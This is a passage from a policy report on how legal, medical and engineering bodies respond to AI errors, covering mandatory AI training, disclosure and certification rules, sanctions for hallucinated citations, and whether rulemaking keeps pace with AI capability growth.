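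All seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's experiment were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. This is to be expected, since the AI systems saw only the altered paper. The chest tightness missing from the scribe's note is the same kind of error. To find such gaps, a person or an AI needs the recording of the visit, the full set of documents or the architect's current drawings, depending on the case. An AI tool that compared the note with the recording would at least have access to the missing symptom.

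The evidence therefore favours dividing the checking between software and professionals. Software should look up every citation and recalculate every beam, because it does both well and without fatigue. Professionals should focus on whether the source supports the point and on what the AI left out, working from material they found themselves as well as what the AI showed them. A second AI can help with both jobs if someone follows up its warnings, as Penda learned.

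Few current rules divide the work this way. If California's courts accept a database search as personal verification under SB 574, the statute will require attorneys to do personally the one task that software does better. Requiring attorneys to read the cases would target the more common danger, but reading 40 cases for ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours.

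## Does required training reduce errors?

Most American lawyers, doctors and engineers must complete hours of continuing education to keep their licences, so a licensing body can require AI training by reserving some of those hours for it. Few have done so. New Jersey will soon require its lawyers to take an hour on technology, which may or may not cover AI, but no medical or engineering board appears to require AI training. Research on professional courses suggests that an hour like New Jersey's would change a few people's habits. No trial has yet shown that AI training reduces the number of errors professionals fail to catch.

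### Technology hours for lawyers

New Jersey lawyers must complete 24 hours of continuing legal education every two years. New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2026) requires at least one of those hours to be on "technology-related subjects". The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies first to lawyers whose two-year cycle ends in December 2027. Lawyers whose current cycle ends in December 2026 have until the end of 2028. According to LawNext, the state supreme court's AI committee had recommended both this requirement and the ABA's comment on technology, but the court rejected the comment.

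The New Jersey courts asked for comments on a draft definition of technology-related subjects in *Requirement for Continuing Legal Education in Technology-Related Subjects* (2025). The final version mentions generative AI by name, but it also covers cybersecurity, electronic evidence, data breaches and the oversight of outside vendors. A lawyer can therefore spend the required hour on cybersecurity alone, without learning that chatbots invent cases.

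California, Florida, New York, North Carolina and the US Virgin Islands also require technology training, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *New Jersey High Court Calls for CLE on Artificial Intelligence*. LawNext counted New Jersey as only the fourth state to do so. The counts may differ because the requirements vary. New York, for example, proposed an hour on cybersecurity, privacy and data protection, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Other states don't seem to be adding such requirements quickly. *2026 CLE Rule Changes* (Peña, 2026), written for the course vendor Lawline, lists changes in five states, and only New Jersey's concerns technology. The other four deal with matters such as reporting cycles and carrying over spare credits.

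California may also require AI training in law school. In March 2026, a State Bar committee discussed adding AI to the six credits of practical training that some law students must complete, according to The Law Reporters' *California State Weighs Rule to Make AI Training Mandatory in Law Schools* (2026). Staff also recommended covering AI in the required professional responsibility course. The change would apply to 25 schools that the ABA does not accredit, but not to the 17 that it does. In a State Bar poll of those 25 schools' deans, 89% agreed that students should receive AI training, but 45% wanted the State Bar to require it. More than half thought their school already prepared students well enough.

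Courts sometimes order individual lawyers to take an AI course. Esquire Deposition Solutions reports that in December 2025 Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, ordered a lawyer to pay the other side $4,000 and attend a course on AI-generated citations. The case involved a declaration that quoted invented deposition testimony. The client seems to have taken the lead in producing the declaration, but the lawyer had conducted the depositions and had the transcripts. The course would help more if the lawyer had not known that AI can invent testimony than if the lawyer knew and still didn't open the transcripts. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) similarly includes mandatory retraining among its possible penalties for doctors.

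### No AI hours for doctors or engineers

The FSMB's 2024 policy recommended requiring continuing medical education on AI, according to CLEAR's *FSMB recommendations on use of AI in clinical care*. No state appears to have followed the recommendation. The FSMB's *Continuing Medical Education Board-by-Board Overview* (2026), last updated in August, shows that 55 of 67 boards require doctors to study particular subjects, but it does not list AI for any of them. Massachusetts comes closest, with three credits on electronic health records. The overview omits an hour on nutrition that the New Mexico Medical Board began requiring in July 2026, so it could also omit a recent AI requirement.

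Since 2025, laws in Louisiana, Texas and West Virginia have called for doctors to study nutrition, and South Carolina has added an hour on human trafficking. Legislatures set these requirements, so the lack of a required hour on AI may only mean that no legislator has pushed for one.

Engineering boards don't appear to require AI hours either, although NCEES calls continuing education essential. Wisconsin requires 30 hours every two years, including at least two on conduct and ethics, according to PDHonline's *Mandatory Continuing Education*. An engineer there could spend many or none of the other hours on AI.

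California has no continuing-education requirement for engineers. Since July 2026, however, they have had to complete an online assessment, with reading material and questions on state law and the board's rules, when they renew their licences, according to PDHengineer's *California Continuing Education or PDH for Professional Engineers*. The board could add a few questions about sealing AI-drafted work, which its existing rules already cover, without creating a new requirement.

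### Attendance, knowledge, behaviour and errors

A lawyer can attend a course and learn nothing, learn that chatbots invent cases but check no more often than before, or check more often but miss the same errors. Attendance, knowledge, checking and errors therefore need separate measurements, but licensing bodies mostly record only attendance, which is the easiest to measure.

| Outcome | What would show it | Who measures it now |
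|---|---|---|
| Attendance | A certificate or an electronic log | New Jersey for lawyers, and nearly all medical boards |
| Knowledge | A test | California for engineers, on law and rules. Missouri for doctors who choose that option |
| Behaviour | Records of how people use and check AI | Researchers, in a few trials |
| Errors | Audits of finished work, or exercises with planted errors | Researchers, in a few trials |

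Regulators often trust professionals to report even their own attendance. New Jersey lawyers certify their own compliance, and California lawyers do so under penalty of perjury, according to the National Academy of Continuing Legal Education's *Using AI in Legal Practice Without Crossing Ethical Lines*. Colorado's medical board may audit up to 5% of renewals each year, so at least 95% go unaudited. Texas is stricter. Since September 2026, doctors there have had to log their courses in an electronic system that the medical board uses to verify completion, according to West's *CME E-Tracking Mandate Begins Sept. 1*. The system should catch doctors who skipped a course, but not those who attended without paying attention.

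Missouri requires doctors to complete 50 hours of continuing medical education every two years, or 40 if they can prove that they took a test after each course. A state bar could offer lawyers a similar choice, such as half an hour of AI training with a test or a full hour without one. A test would show whether lawyers had understood the warning about fake cases generated by AI, but not whether they would act on it.

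### How much ordinary courses achieve

The best evidence on whether courses change what professionals do comes from healthcare. Cochrane's 2021 review, *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, covered 215 studies of courses, seminars and workshops, with more than 28,000 health professionals. Where researchers recorded only whether people followed a recommended practice, training raised the share who did by a median of 4 percentage points and an average of 6.8. For patients' health, the median improvement was 0.1 points and the average was 3.3. The middle half of the comparisons on practice ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to one of 13.

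A gain of 4 percentage points can reduce errors by more than 4%. Suppose lawyers check the citations in 70% of AI-drafted briefs, and a one-hour course raises this to 74%. If one in ten unchecked briefs contains a fake case, and checking catches every fake, the number of briefs with fake cases falls from 300 to 260 per 10,000, a 13% reduction. But if lawyers then drafted 16% more briefs with AI, the number would go back to about 300.

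New Jersey's required hour may achieve less than the meetings in these studies. The studies tested whether meetings improved particular practices, whereas New Jersey lawyers can choose almost any course on technology. The review's search for studies also ended in November 2016, long before ChatGPT, and it included only health professionals. There seem to be no comparable trials of mandatory continuing education for lawyers or engineers.

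Cochrane also found that meetings tended to produce larger gains when the behaviour was simple, when the outcome was important and when few people had been following the practice beforehand. Gains were also larger when organisers gave participants feedback or compared them with their peers. These patterns are only suggestive because they come from comparing different studies, but they are consistent with what happened in the Nairobi clinics, where managers began coaching and ranking clinicians, who then acted on more of the AI's alerts.

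If the patterns hold, a short course is a reasonable way to teach lawyers to look up every citation, because the habit is simple and its benefit is obvious. Teaching a doctor to notice that an AI scribe left out a patient's chest tightness should be much harder. The gains also tended to be smaller in studies with longer follow-up, so the effect of training that lawyers must take only once every two years may fade before they repeat it.

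### What happened when judges and doctors had AI training

The largest trial of AI training for legal professionals took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training on how to use it. The second got the same assistant, but a general course on technology and law instead of the AI training. The third got only the general course. The AI training lasted nine hours, according to an earlier summary by Ash.

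Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as judges who had access to it but took only the general course. More of the first group's requests were for help with tasks such as improving or summarising text, and fewer were open-ended legal questions, where hallucination is more likely and checking takes longer. New Jersey's technology hour is closer to the general course, which is a reason to doubt that an hour on technology in general will do much to change how lawyers use a particular tool.

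The change in how judges used JudgeGPT doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, even though it looks like safer practice. Suppose a judge with the general course asks 100 questions, 40 of them open-ended, while a judge with the specific training asks 400, 100 of them open-ended. The second judge asks a smaller share of these risky questions but more of them in total. Training that makes people both more careful and more enthusiastic can therefore increase the total number of errors.

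Mehmood and colleagues found that courts with a typical share of judges who had both JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and slightly fewer of their decisions went to appeal. But appeals are a poor measure of AI errors, because the losing side may not notice an error or be able to afford an appeal.

Trials with doctors come closer to measuring errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians first took a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Errors planted in some of the advice still misled many of them. Physicians who could see the flawed advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who could see sound advice. The course may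 have reduced errors, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained group for comparison.

The later trial of accuracy warnings has the same limitation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* required physicians to have at least 10 hours of structured training on a language model, including hands-on practice in evaluating its output. The warnings helped even after that training. A warning has the advantage of appearing when the doctor is about to decide, so it doesn't depend on the doctor remembering a lesson from months earlier.

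Training may be better at helping people benefit from good advice than at helping them catch bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI support helps doctors more when they have had AI-literacy training. That would be a good reason for a hospital to train its doctors, but a licensing board also has to consider what happens when the advice is wrong.

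### Is one hour worth requiring?

The best argument for a mandatory hour of AI training is that it adds almost no burden. New Jersey kept its total at 24 hours, so the new hour replaces one on another subject. A mandate also reaches lawyers who would never choose an AI course, such as solo lawyers with nobody to organise training for them. And a lawyer who has taken an hour of training on invented citations can no longer tell a judge that they didn't know chatbots invent cases, as the lawyer in the Avianca case did in 2023.

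Lawyers' excuse that they didn't know AI could invent cases was more believable in 2023 than it is now, after hundreds of published decisions. The family lawyer in Pfefferkorn's sample who kept reoffending had presumably heard about hallucinations by the second time. If most lawyers who file fake cases today already know the risk but are careless or short of time, telling them about it again will change little.

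An hour of training can also go out of date quickly. A lawyer who takes the course at the start of one two-year cycle and at the end of the next will go nearly four years between lessons. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's rate of false citations rose sharply in less than half that time. A requirement can remain in place long after the concern behind it has faded. Nevada required newly licensed doctors to take four hours of training on bioterrorism and weapons of mass destruction until a 2025 law removed the requirement.

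Some lessons, such as "look up every case", are as useful now as they were in 2023. But the Pakistani trial favours training on a specific tool, the kind of training that goes out of date fastest. Licensing bodies are badly placed to provide it because they don't know which tools each professional uses. Law firms and hospitals do know, and they can train people when they introduce a tool and again after a major update. A licensing body could give credit for that training and use its own required hour to teach habits that apply to every tool.

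The hour would also be more useful if lawyers spent part of it looking for errors. A course could give them a short brief with ten planted errors, including invented cases, real cases that don't support the argument and a missing authority that goes against the client. After 20 minutes, the instructor would show each lawyer what they had missed. This kind of feedback seemed to help in the Cochrane review, and it may affect an overconfident lawyer more than a story about someone else's mistake.

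The test brief would also produce the missing evidence. New Jersey's staggered deadlines allow one comparison, because during 2028 one group of lawyers will have completed the required hour and the other may not have. But if 1% of briefs contain a fake case and training cuts that rate by 13%, a researcher would need more than 80,000 briefs from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A course provider could learn more from a few hundred students by randomly giving half of them the test brief before the lesson and the other half afterwards. Testing both groups again six months later with a new brief would show whether they had kept up the habit.

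## Do disclosure rules and penalties reduce errors?

In addition to the guidance from bar associations, some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output, and many penalise lawyers who file false citations. Nobody seems to have measured how these rules or penalties affect the error rate. But lawyers in at least one court have almost entirely ignored a disclosure rule, and typical fines look too small to give lawyers a financial reason to check carefully.

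### What the orders require

In the United States, the requirements can differ from one judge to the next. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) gives examples. The federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output. Sharon Coleman, a federal judge in northern Illinois, forbids using AI to "draft memoranda". The Illinois Supreme Court advised its state's judges not to ask for disclosure, because it thinks the existing conduct rules are enough, but several Illinois judges ask anyway. Texas has proposed a narrower rule under which, according to Demir, anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

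*How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that 82 of the 249 had AI rules or guidance, 19 required disclosure and 6 banned some uses. Saskatchewan's labour board asks for a single sentence saying that a party used AI, while the Alberta Utilities Commission asks which paragraphs involved AI and how it was used. Two labour boards ban AI-generated witness statements, which is sensible because witnesses should give their own account. Ontario requires a certificate of authenticity in every factum (a written legal argument), whether or not the lawyer used AI.

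### Hardly anyone discloses

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration in the first paragraph of any document that contains AI-generated content. The court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, and "only three or four" included the declaration, Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Crampton thought that people were either not using AI, unaware of the rule or deliberately ignoring it.

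The first explanation is hard to believe. Crampton said in Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI. We can't tell from a show of hands how many of those lawyers put AI-written text into court filings, and a lawyer who only researches with AI may not have to declare it. But if even 2% of the filings contained AI text, more than 500 should have carried a declaration.

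Crampton has threatened to make lawyers pay costs for hiding their AI use. But a judge usually cannot tell that a lawyer used AI unless the document contains an obvious AI error, which the court can already penalise. The threat therefore does little to deter lawyers whose filings have no obvious errors.

National Law Review goes further, objecting that Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already makes a lawyer who signs a court paper certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. A lawyer who files unchecked citations has already violated that certification, and there is little reason to think a second one would change their behaviour. A ban such as Coleman's also leaves a gap, since a lawyer could find a fake case while researching with AI and then write the memorandum by hand.

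Crampton's best argument for disclosure is that opponents would read the citations more carefully after seeing the declaration. This could work while AI use is unusual. Once most briefs carry the declaration, as they may in California when its disclosure requirement begins in January, it will no longer help opponents choose which briefs to check. A disclosure rule also gives careful lawyers a reason not to disclose, because admitting AI use attracts extra scrutiny. Macintosh Zheng suggests promising lawyers that courts won't hold a disclosure against them. That would help with suspicious judges, but not with the scrutiny from opponents that the rule is meant to produce.

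### The case for a certificate

Certification is easier to defend than disclosure, particularly in Ontario's form. Lawyers there sign the same certificate whether or not they used AI, so they have nothing to gain by hiding its use. The certificate also covers fake cases that came from a client, a colleague or an old brief.

A more specific certificate could also make it easier to sanction lawyers in courts that require proof of bad faith. Federal appeals courts disagree about when judges may impose sanctions for Rule 11 violations that they raise on their own. Most ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have done the same, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires subjective bad faith. In 2024, a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, avoided sanctions under that standard after filing three fake cases that Cohen had supplied. The lawyer believed that another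 attorney had found them, and the judge saw at most "extreme carelessness". Rule 11 requires lawyers to promise only a "reasonable inquiry". If the lawyer had been required to certify that he had personally looked up every case, he would have had to either do so or knowingly lie.

Lawyers also see a certificate when they file, even if they have never read an ethics opinion. But they may paste it into their template and stop noticing it, much as the Nairobi clinicians clicked past red alerts. So I expect a certificate to make careless lawyers easier to punish, but only some of them more careful.

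A proposal in National Law Review would require lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite, rather than just promise that their citations are real. The court's filing system would reject any brief with a citation that has no matching copy. The proposal assumes that a hallucinated case "would have no text", but in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, the lawyers filed excerpts of invented opinions, with the names of real judges, when the judge asked for the missing decisions. The filing system would do better to look up each case in an independent database.

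### Penalties since Mata

*Mata* was the first federal case about AI hallucinations in a court filing. The plaintiff was suing the airline Avianca, which argued that he had missed a two-year deadline in an international treaty. His lawyers responded with a brief drafted by ChatGPT that cited nine non-existent cases, and they kept defending the citations after learning that the cases might be false. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. The client lost the case. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, points out that the appeals court had never settled how the treaty's deadline works, so the lawyers gave up a chance to make a real argument.

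Rodriguez collected 50 federal cases from June 2023 to November 2025 in which a judge decided whether to sanction a lawyer under Rule 11 for hallucinated content. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 of them and used other powers in two more. Fines were the most common sanction, ranging from $250 to $7,500. The median across the 31 cases with a fine was $2,000, and some fines were split between several lawyers. In ten cases the judge made the lawyer pay some of the other side's legal costs, and the largest such award was $85,567.75.

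He concludes that these sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, citing the growing number of cases and the judges who have said the same. The growth in cases is weak evidence, since AI use has grown too. His argument from deterrence theory is stronger. Punishment deters when it is certain, severe and quick, and Rule 11 often falls short on all three. Some judges only issue a warning, and most fines are small. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing, and a lawyer who does so avoids the motion.

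Rodriguez would abolish this 21-day "safe harbor" for fake authorities, apply the reasonable-lawyer test everywhere and let judges award legal costs without a motion from the other side. The last change looks the most useful, since it would raise the typical penalty and compensate the people who did the checking. Macintosh Zheng wants courts to give people a way out when they find their own mistake, but abolishing the safe harbor would give lawyers less reason to withdraw a brief quickly, because they could no longer escape sanctions by doing so. Rodriguez's draft reduces this problem by letting the judge take the withdrawal into account. Abolition might not affect many cases anyway, because judges started the proceedings themselves in all 50 of his cases, and the safe harbor doesn't apply then.

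### Honesty after the mistake

Judges are already more lenient with lawyers who admit their errors. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Nearly every error that mattered a lot to the case had serious consequences. But such consequences were much less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the error, and more common when the lawyer gave misleading explanations, blamed someone else or made further mistakes after being told. Some of this difference may arise because small mistakes are easier to admit. Still, a lawyer who finds a fake case in a filed brief has good reason to tell the judge the same day.

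This pattern also limits how much penalties can reduce carelessness. If the heaviest penalties fall on lawyers who lie, they mainly deter lying, and a hurried lawyer who would confess if caught has less to fear.

### From fines to suspensions

Penalties became much heavier in 2026. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes several from March alone. A federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay more than $30,000 of the other side's fees. An Oregon judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, so the fake citations harmed the clients too. An Alabama judge suspended a lawyer from that federal district for three months, and another recommended that the state bar find a lawyer incompetent to practise.

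Courts still impose small penalties. In November, a Delaware magistrate judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations was fined and referred to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

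One suspension can also lead to others. In June the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended a lawyer for six months for filing AI hallucinations and making false statements about his AI use. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals extended the suspension to the immigration courts, although he had argued that a duty to disclose AI use or verify his work would be enough to protect the public.

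Ohio's supreme court went further on 24 November, when it indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer. The fake cases named in the headline of *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (Kasler, 2026) were only part of the reason. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026) reports that the complaint covered five client matters. The lawyer owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, including $625,000 from a malpractice suit by a couple she had represented in a roof dispute.

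In the AI matter, a federal judge asked her for copies of four cases that nobody could find, and she sent 1,395 pages that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases with different dates, courts or names, and did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The judge fined her $7,500, equal to the highest fine in Rodriguez's survey. She agreed to pay $250 a month, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. The case is therefore poor evidence that a lawyer will lose a licence over fake citations alone, but better evidence that a fine has little effect on someone who already can't pay their debts.

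In July an Ontario tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. This may be the first Canadian suspension based partly on AI use, according to Mach (2026) in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*. Dino (2026) reports in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* that a British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions.

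The US Justice Department's internal ethics office revealed in November that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over issues that included putting confidential documents into a public AI tool and misleading a judge about how AI errors got into a filing, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). Neither has lost a licence. The referrals went to another unit in the department, which can make recommendations to the state bars.

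### Does skipping the check pay?

Suppose a careful check of an AI-drafted brief costs a lawyer $900 in time. If the lawyer skips it, there is a 10% chance that the brief contains a fake citation and a 50% chance that somebody catches the fake. The lawyer then has a 5% chance of getting caught, and a $5,000 fine costs $250 on average. A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check. To change that, the total loss when caught has to exceed $18,000:

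*loss needed to deter = cost of the check ÷ (chance of a fake × chance of getting caught)*

The fine is only part of that loss. The lawyer may also have to pay the other side's fees, and future clients can find the judge's decision with a quick search. If one in 50 lawyers who get caught loses $500,000 in earnings through a long suspension, that adds $10,000 to the average loss. The fine brings this to $15,000, and another $3,000 in lost business would reach the threshold. But a lawyer who plans to confess immediately could reasonably estimate a much lower risk of suspension.

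Raising the penalty is only one way to change the result.

| | Cost of the check | Chance of a fake | Chance of getting caught | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $900 | 10% | 50% | $18,000 |
| Fakes are easier to catch | $900 | 10% | 90% | $10,000 |
| Checking is cheaper | $100 | 10% | 50% | $2,000 |
| Lawyer believes fakes are very rare | $900 | 0.1% | 50% | $1,800,000 |

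Reducing the cost of checking has the largest effect. If software cut it to $100, even the median fine in Rodriguez's cases would be about enough to make checking worthwhile. The lawyer's share of the cost also depends on the fee arrangement, since a lawyer on a fixed fee cannot pass the $900 on to the client.

Judges are trying to make errors more likely to be caught by penalizing lawyers who miss them in their opponents' filings. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the opponents, who had not noticed them. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a dog custody dispute in which one lawyer cited two fake cases. The opposing lawyer missed them and drafted an order that cited them, which the judge adopted. On appeal, the second lawyer's client lost the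 right to object to the fake cases. This is hard on a client who did nothing wrong, but it gives lawyers a strong reason to check their opponents' citations.

Software could also help catch bad citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI models look for them. GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, found 84.4% of the bad citations. But its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong. A court could use such a tool to choose which citations a clerk should look up, but not to reject briefs automatically.

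The last row of the table shows why fines do little to deter people who don't know the risk, such as the *Mata* lawyers. A lawyer who thinks there is no chance of a fake citation expects to lose nothing by skipping the check, however large the fine. News of a penalty can correct that belief, so the first few sanctions, issued before the warning was widely known, may have done more good than their size suggests. People who represent themselves are less likely to hear such news, and they have no law licence to lose.

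### No known cases against doctors

No medical board appears to have publicly disciplined a doctor over generative AI. Engineering is less clear, because each state board publishes its own decisions and nobody seems to have collected the ones that involve AI.

Medical boards may record AI errors simply as poor records, so the absence of medical cases does not show that doctors are using AI well. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Adverse Actions Report* (2025) includes a case of inadequate documentation and "cloning of records", which usually means copying old notes into new ones. An entry about AI-generated notes that a doctor had not read could look much the same. Sherman asks boards whether their process would identify an AI-related complaint if one "arrived tomorrow".

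Discipline is also slow. The North Carolina case began with a patient's complaint in 2022 and appeared in the report in October 2025. At that pace, a 2024 complaint about an AI scribe would lead to a public decision in 2027. An engineering case could take even longer.

Without published disciplinary decisions, doctors have no example to learn from. A doctor deciding whether to read the fortieth AI-drafted note of the day has probably never heard of a colleague losing a licence for failing to read one. A malpractice suit is a more realistic worry, but only if the error injures the patient and somebody traces the injury back to the note. To make their AI policies a deterrent, medical boards could start by recording whether AI played a part in each case and publishing the first few AI-related decisions in enough detail for other doctors to recognise the mistake.

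## Can professional bodies keep up with AI?

Professional bodies were fairly quick to advise their members on generative AI but slow to make the advice binding. They have been slower still to deal with AI agents, and they have little power over AI that works without a professional. Slow rulemaking only does harm if the rules stop fitting the technology in the meantime, and some rules go out of date much faster than others.

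### From first use to first rule

Nobody keeps an official list of each profession's first AI texts, so earlier examples than these may exist.

| | Law | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | 2025, when about a tenth of new federal complaints showed signs of AI drafting | 2024, when nearly 70% of physicians surveyed used some kind of AI | No reliable figure |
| Guidance | November 2023 (California) | November 2023 (AMA) | 2024 (Texas and ASCE) |
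| Text on agents | February 2026 (Oregon) | October 2026 (AMA) | None known |
| Binding rule on AI | January 2026 (Colorado) | January 2025 (California's disclosure law) | None known in the United States |

California's lawyers had guidance within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when Shah and Levy's detector flagged only 1% of new complaints. Doctors seem to have adopted AI sooner. The share of doctors using it rose from 38% in 2023 to nearly 70% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization’s needs*. But the association's surveys cover all kinds of AI, so they overstate the use of generative AI.

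Binding rules took much longer. In medicine they came about 25 months after ChatGPT's release, and in law about 37 months after. Some courts moved faster, including Canada's Federal Court, which has required disclosure of AI use since December 2023.

AI agents reached patients before doctors had much guidance on the technology. American regulators cleared UpDoc, an AI agent that adjusts insulin doses, in December 2025. The American Medical Association released its governance framework for agentic AI ten months later (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*).

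In engineering, the ACEC Research Institute concluded in August 2026 that AI was developing faster than industry standards, regulatory guidance and accepted practice. This is a judgment based on interviews and published literature, not a measurement of the delay.

### California since August 2025

California's lawyers are the best case for measuring the delay, because public records date nearly every step.

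| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | The state supreme court directs the State Bar to consider adding AI guidance, including on agents, to the comments on the conduct rules |
| 13 March 2026 | A State Bar committee approves draft changes |
| 4 May 2026 | The first comment period closes |
| May 2026 | The State Bar's trustees approve new guidance with a section on agents |
| 12 June 2026 | The committee approves a revised draft |
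| 6 August 2026 | The second comment period closes |
| 30 September 2026 | The governor signs SB 574, a separate statute on lawyers' use of AI |
| 12 January 2027 | A further comment period closes |

The last date, from the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page, is about 16.7 months after the court's letter. The conduct rules will still not be final then, because any change needs the supreme court's approval, as Mohebbi and Brewer explained to the trustees.

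Public consultation accounts for relatively little of this time. The first two comment periods lasted 45 days each, according to the State Bar of California. If the latest one is equally long, the public will have had 135 of the 508 days to comment, or 27%. The committee took 203 days to approve its first draft.

The consultation also seems to have been useful. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment*, recalls asking in the first round for clearer standards on communication and confidentiality. In June, the committee rewrote its comments on both and dropped the requirement to verify every AI output.

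California's legislature moved faster. Law360's *Bill Regulating Attorney AI Use Passes California Senate* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 5 January 2026, and the Senate passed it 39–0 that month. The governor signed it less than nine months after the January introduction. FastDemocracy's *Generative artificial intelligence* dates the introduction to February 2025, probably because legislators put the AI provisions into an older bill. Legislators also had existing guidance to work from. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* reports that the bill turned guidance from the state's Judicial Council into law.

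Neither California's proposed ethics rules for lawyers nor its legislation has dealt well with AI agents. The state supreme court asked about agents specifically, but the committee's first draft of the rules never used the term, as the Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* pointed out. SB 574's provisions for attorneys don't mention agents either. The State Bar's guidance is the most detailed text, but it isn't binding and came about nine months after the court's letter.

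### How far AI moved in the meantime

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The growth over any delay is then:

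*growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ months per doubling)*

In the 16.7 months between the California court's letter and the end of the comment period, the length of task that AI models can manage would double about 4.6 times. If models could manage a one-hour task at the start, they could manage a task of about 25 hours by the end.

By METR's figures, models could manage tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is about 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At that rate, California's delay would correspond to 16-fold growth instead of 25-fold. The comparison is rough because METR now uses harder tasks.

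The next table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time.

| Delay | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| One 45-day comment period | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| SB 574, from introduction to signature (8.8 months) | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| California's conduct rules so far (16.7 months) | 25-fold | 5-fold |
| A review every two years | 100-fold | 10-fold |

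These numbers are a poor guide to professional work. A programmer can often test whether code works, while a client may not learn for years whether a contract was well drafted. The numbers are also based on a 50% success rate, which no law firm would accept from an assistant. Models can complete only much shorter tasks at a 99% success rate, and the length of those tasks may grow at a different pace. The calculation also assumes that a recent trend held for the whole period and will continue into January. Even if a model can do 25 times as much work, its mistakes per page don't increase 25-fold.

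Longer tasks leave more to check. Suppose a lawyer needs six minutes to review AI output that would take a person an hour to produce. If review time grows in proportion, output that would take a person 25 hours needs two and a half hours of review. A rule to review all AI output would then take far more time to follow, even if its wording stayed the same. The lawyer's duty to look up every citation in a brief would take about as long as before.

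### Is self-regulation too slow?

People were complaining that regulators couldn't keep up with technology long before ChatGPT. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert called this "the pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book they edited. Applied to the professions, the argument is that AI changes professional work faster than professional bodies change their binding rules, so the rules stop fitting the work. On this argument, the bodies can't speed up much without giving up the consultation that makes their rules workable, and their members' interests also differ from the public's, so somebody else should write the rules.

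California's experience supports the claim about speed, at least for binding rules. Whether the rules become outdated depends on what they require. A duty to open each cited case will still make sense in ten years, but a duty to approve each step an agent takes may be unworkable once the agent takes 5,000 steps.

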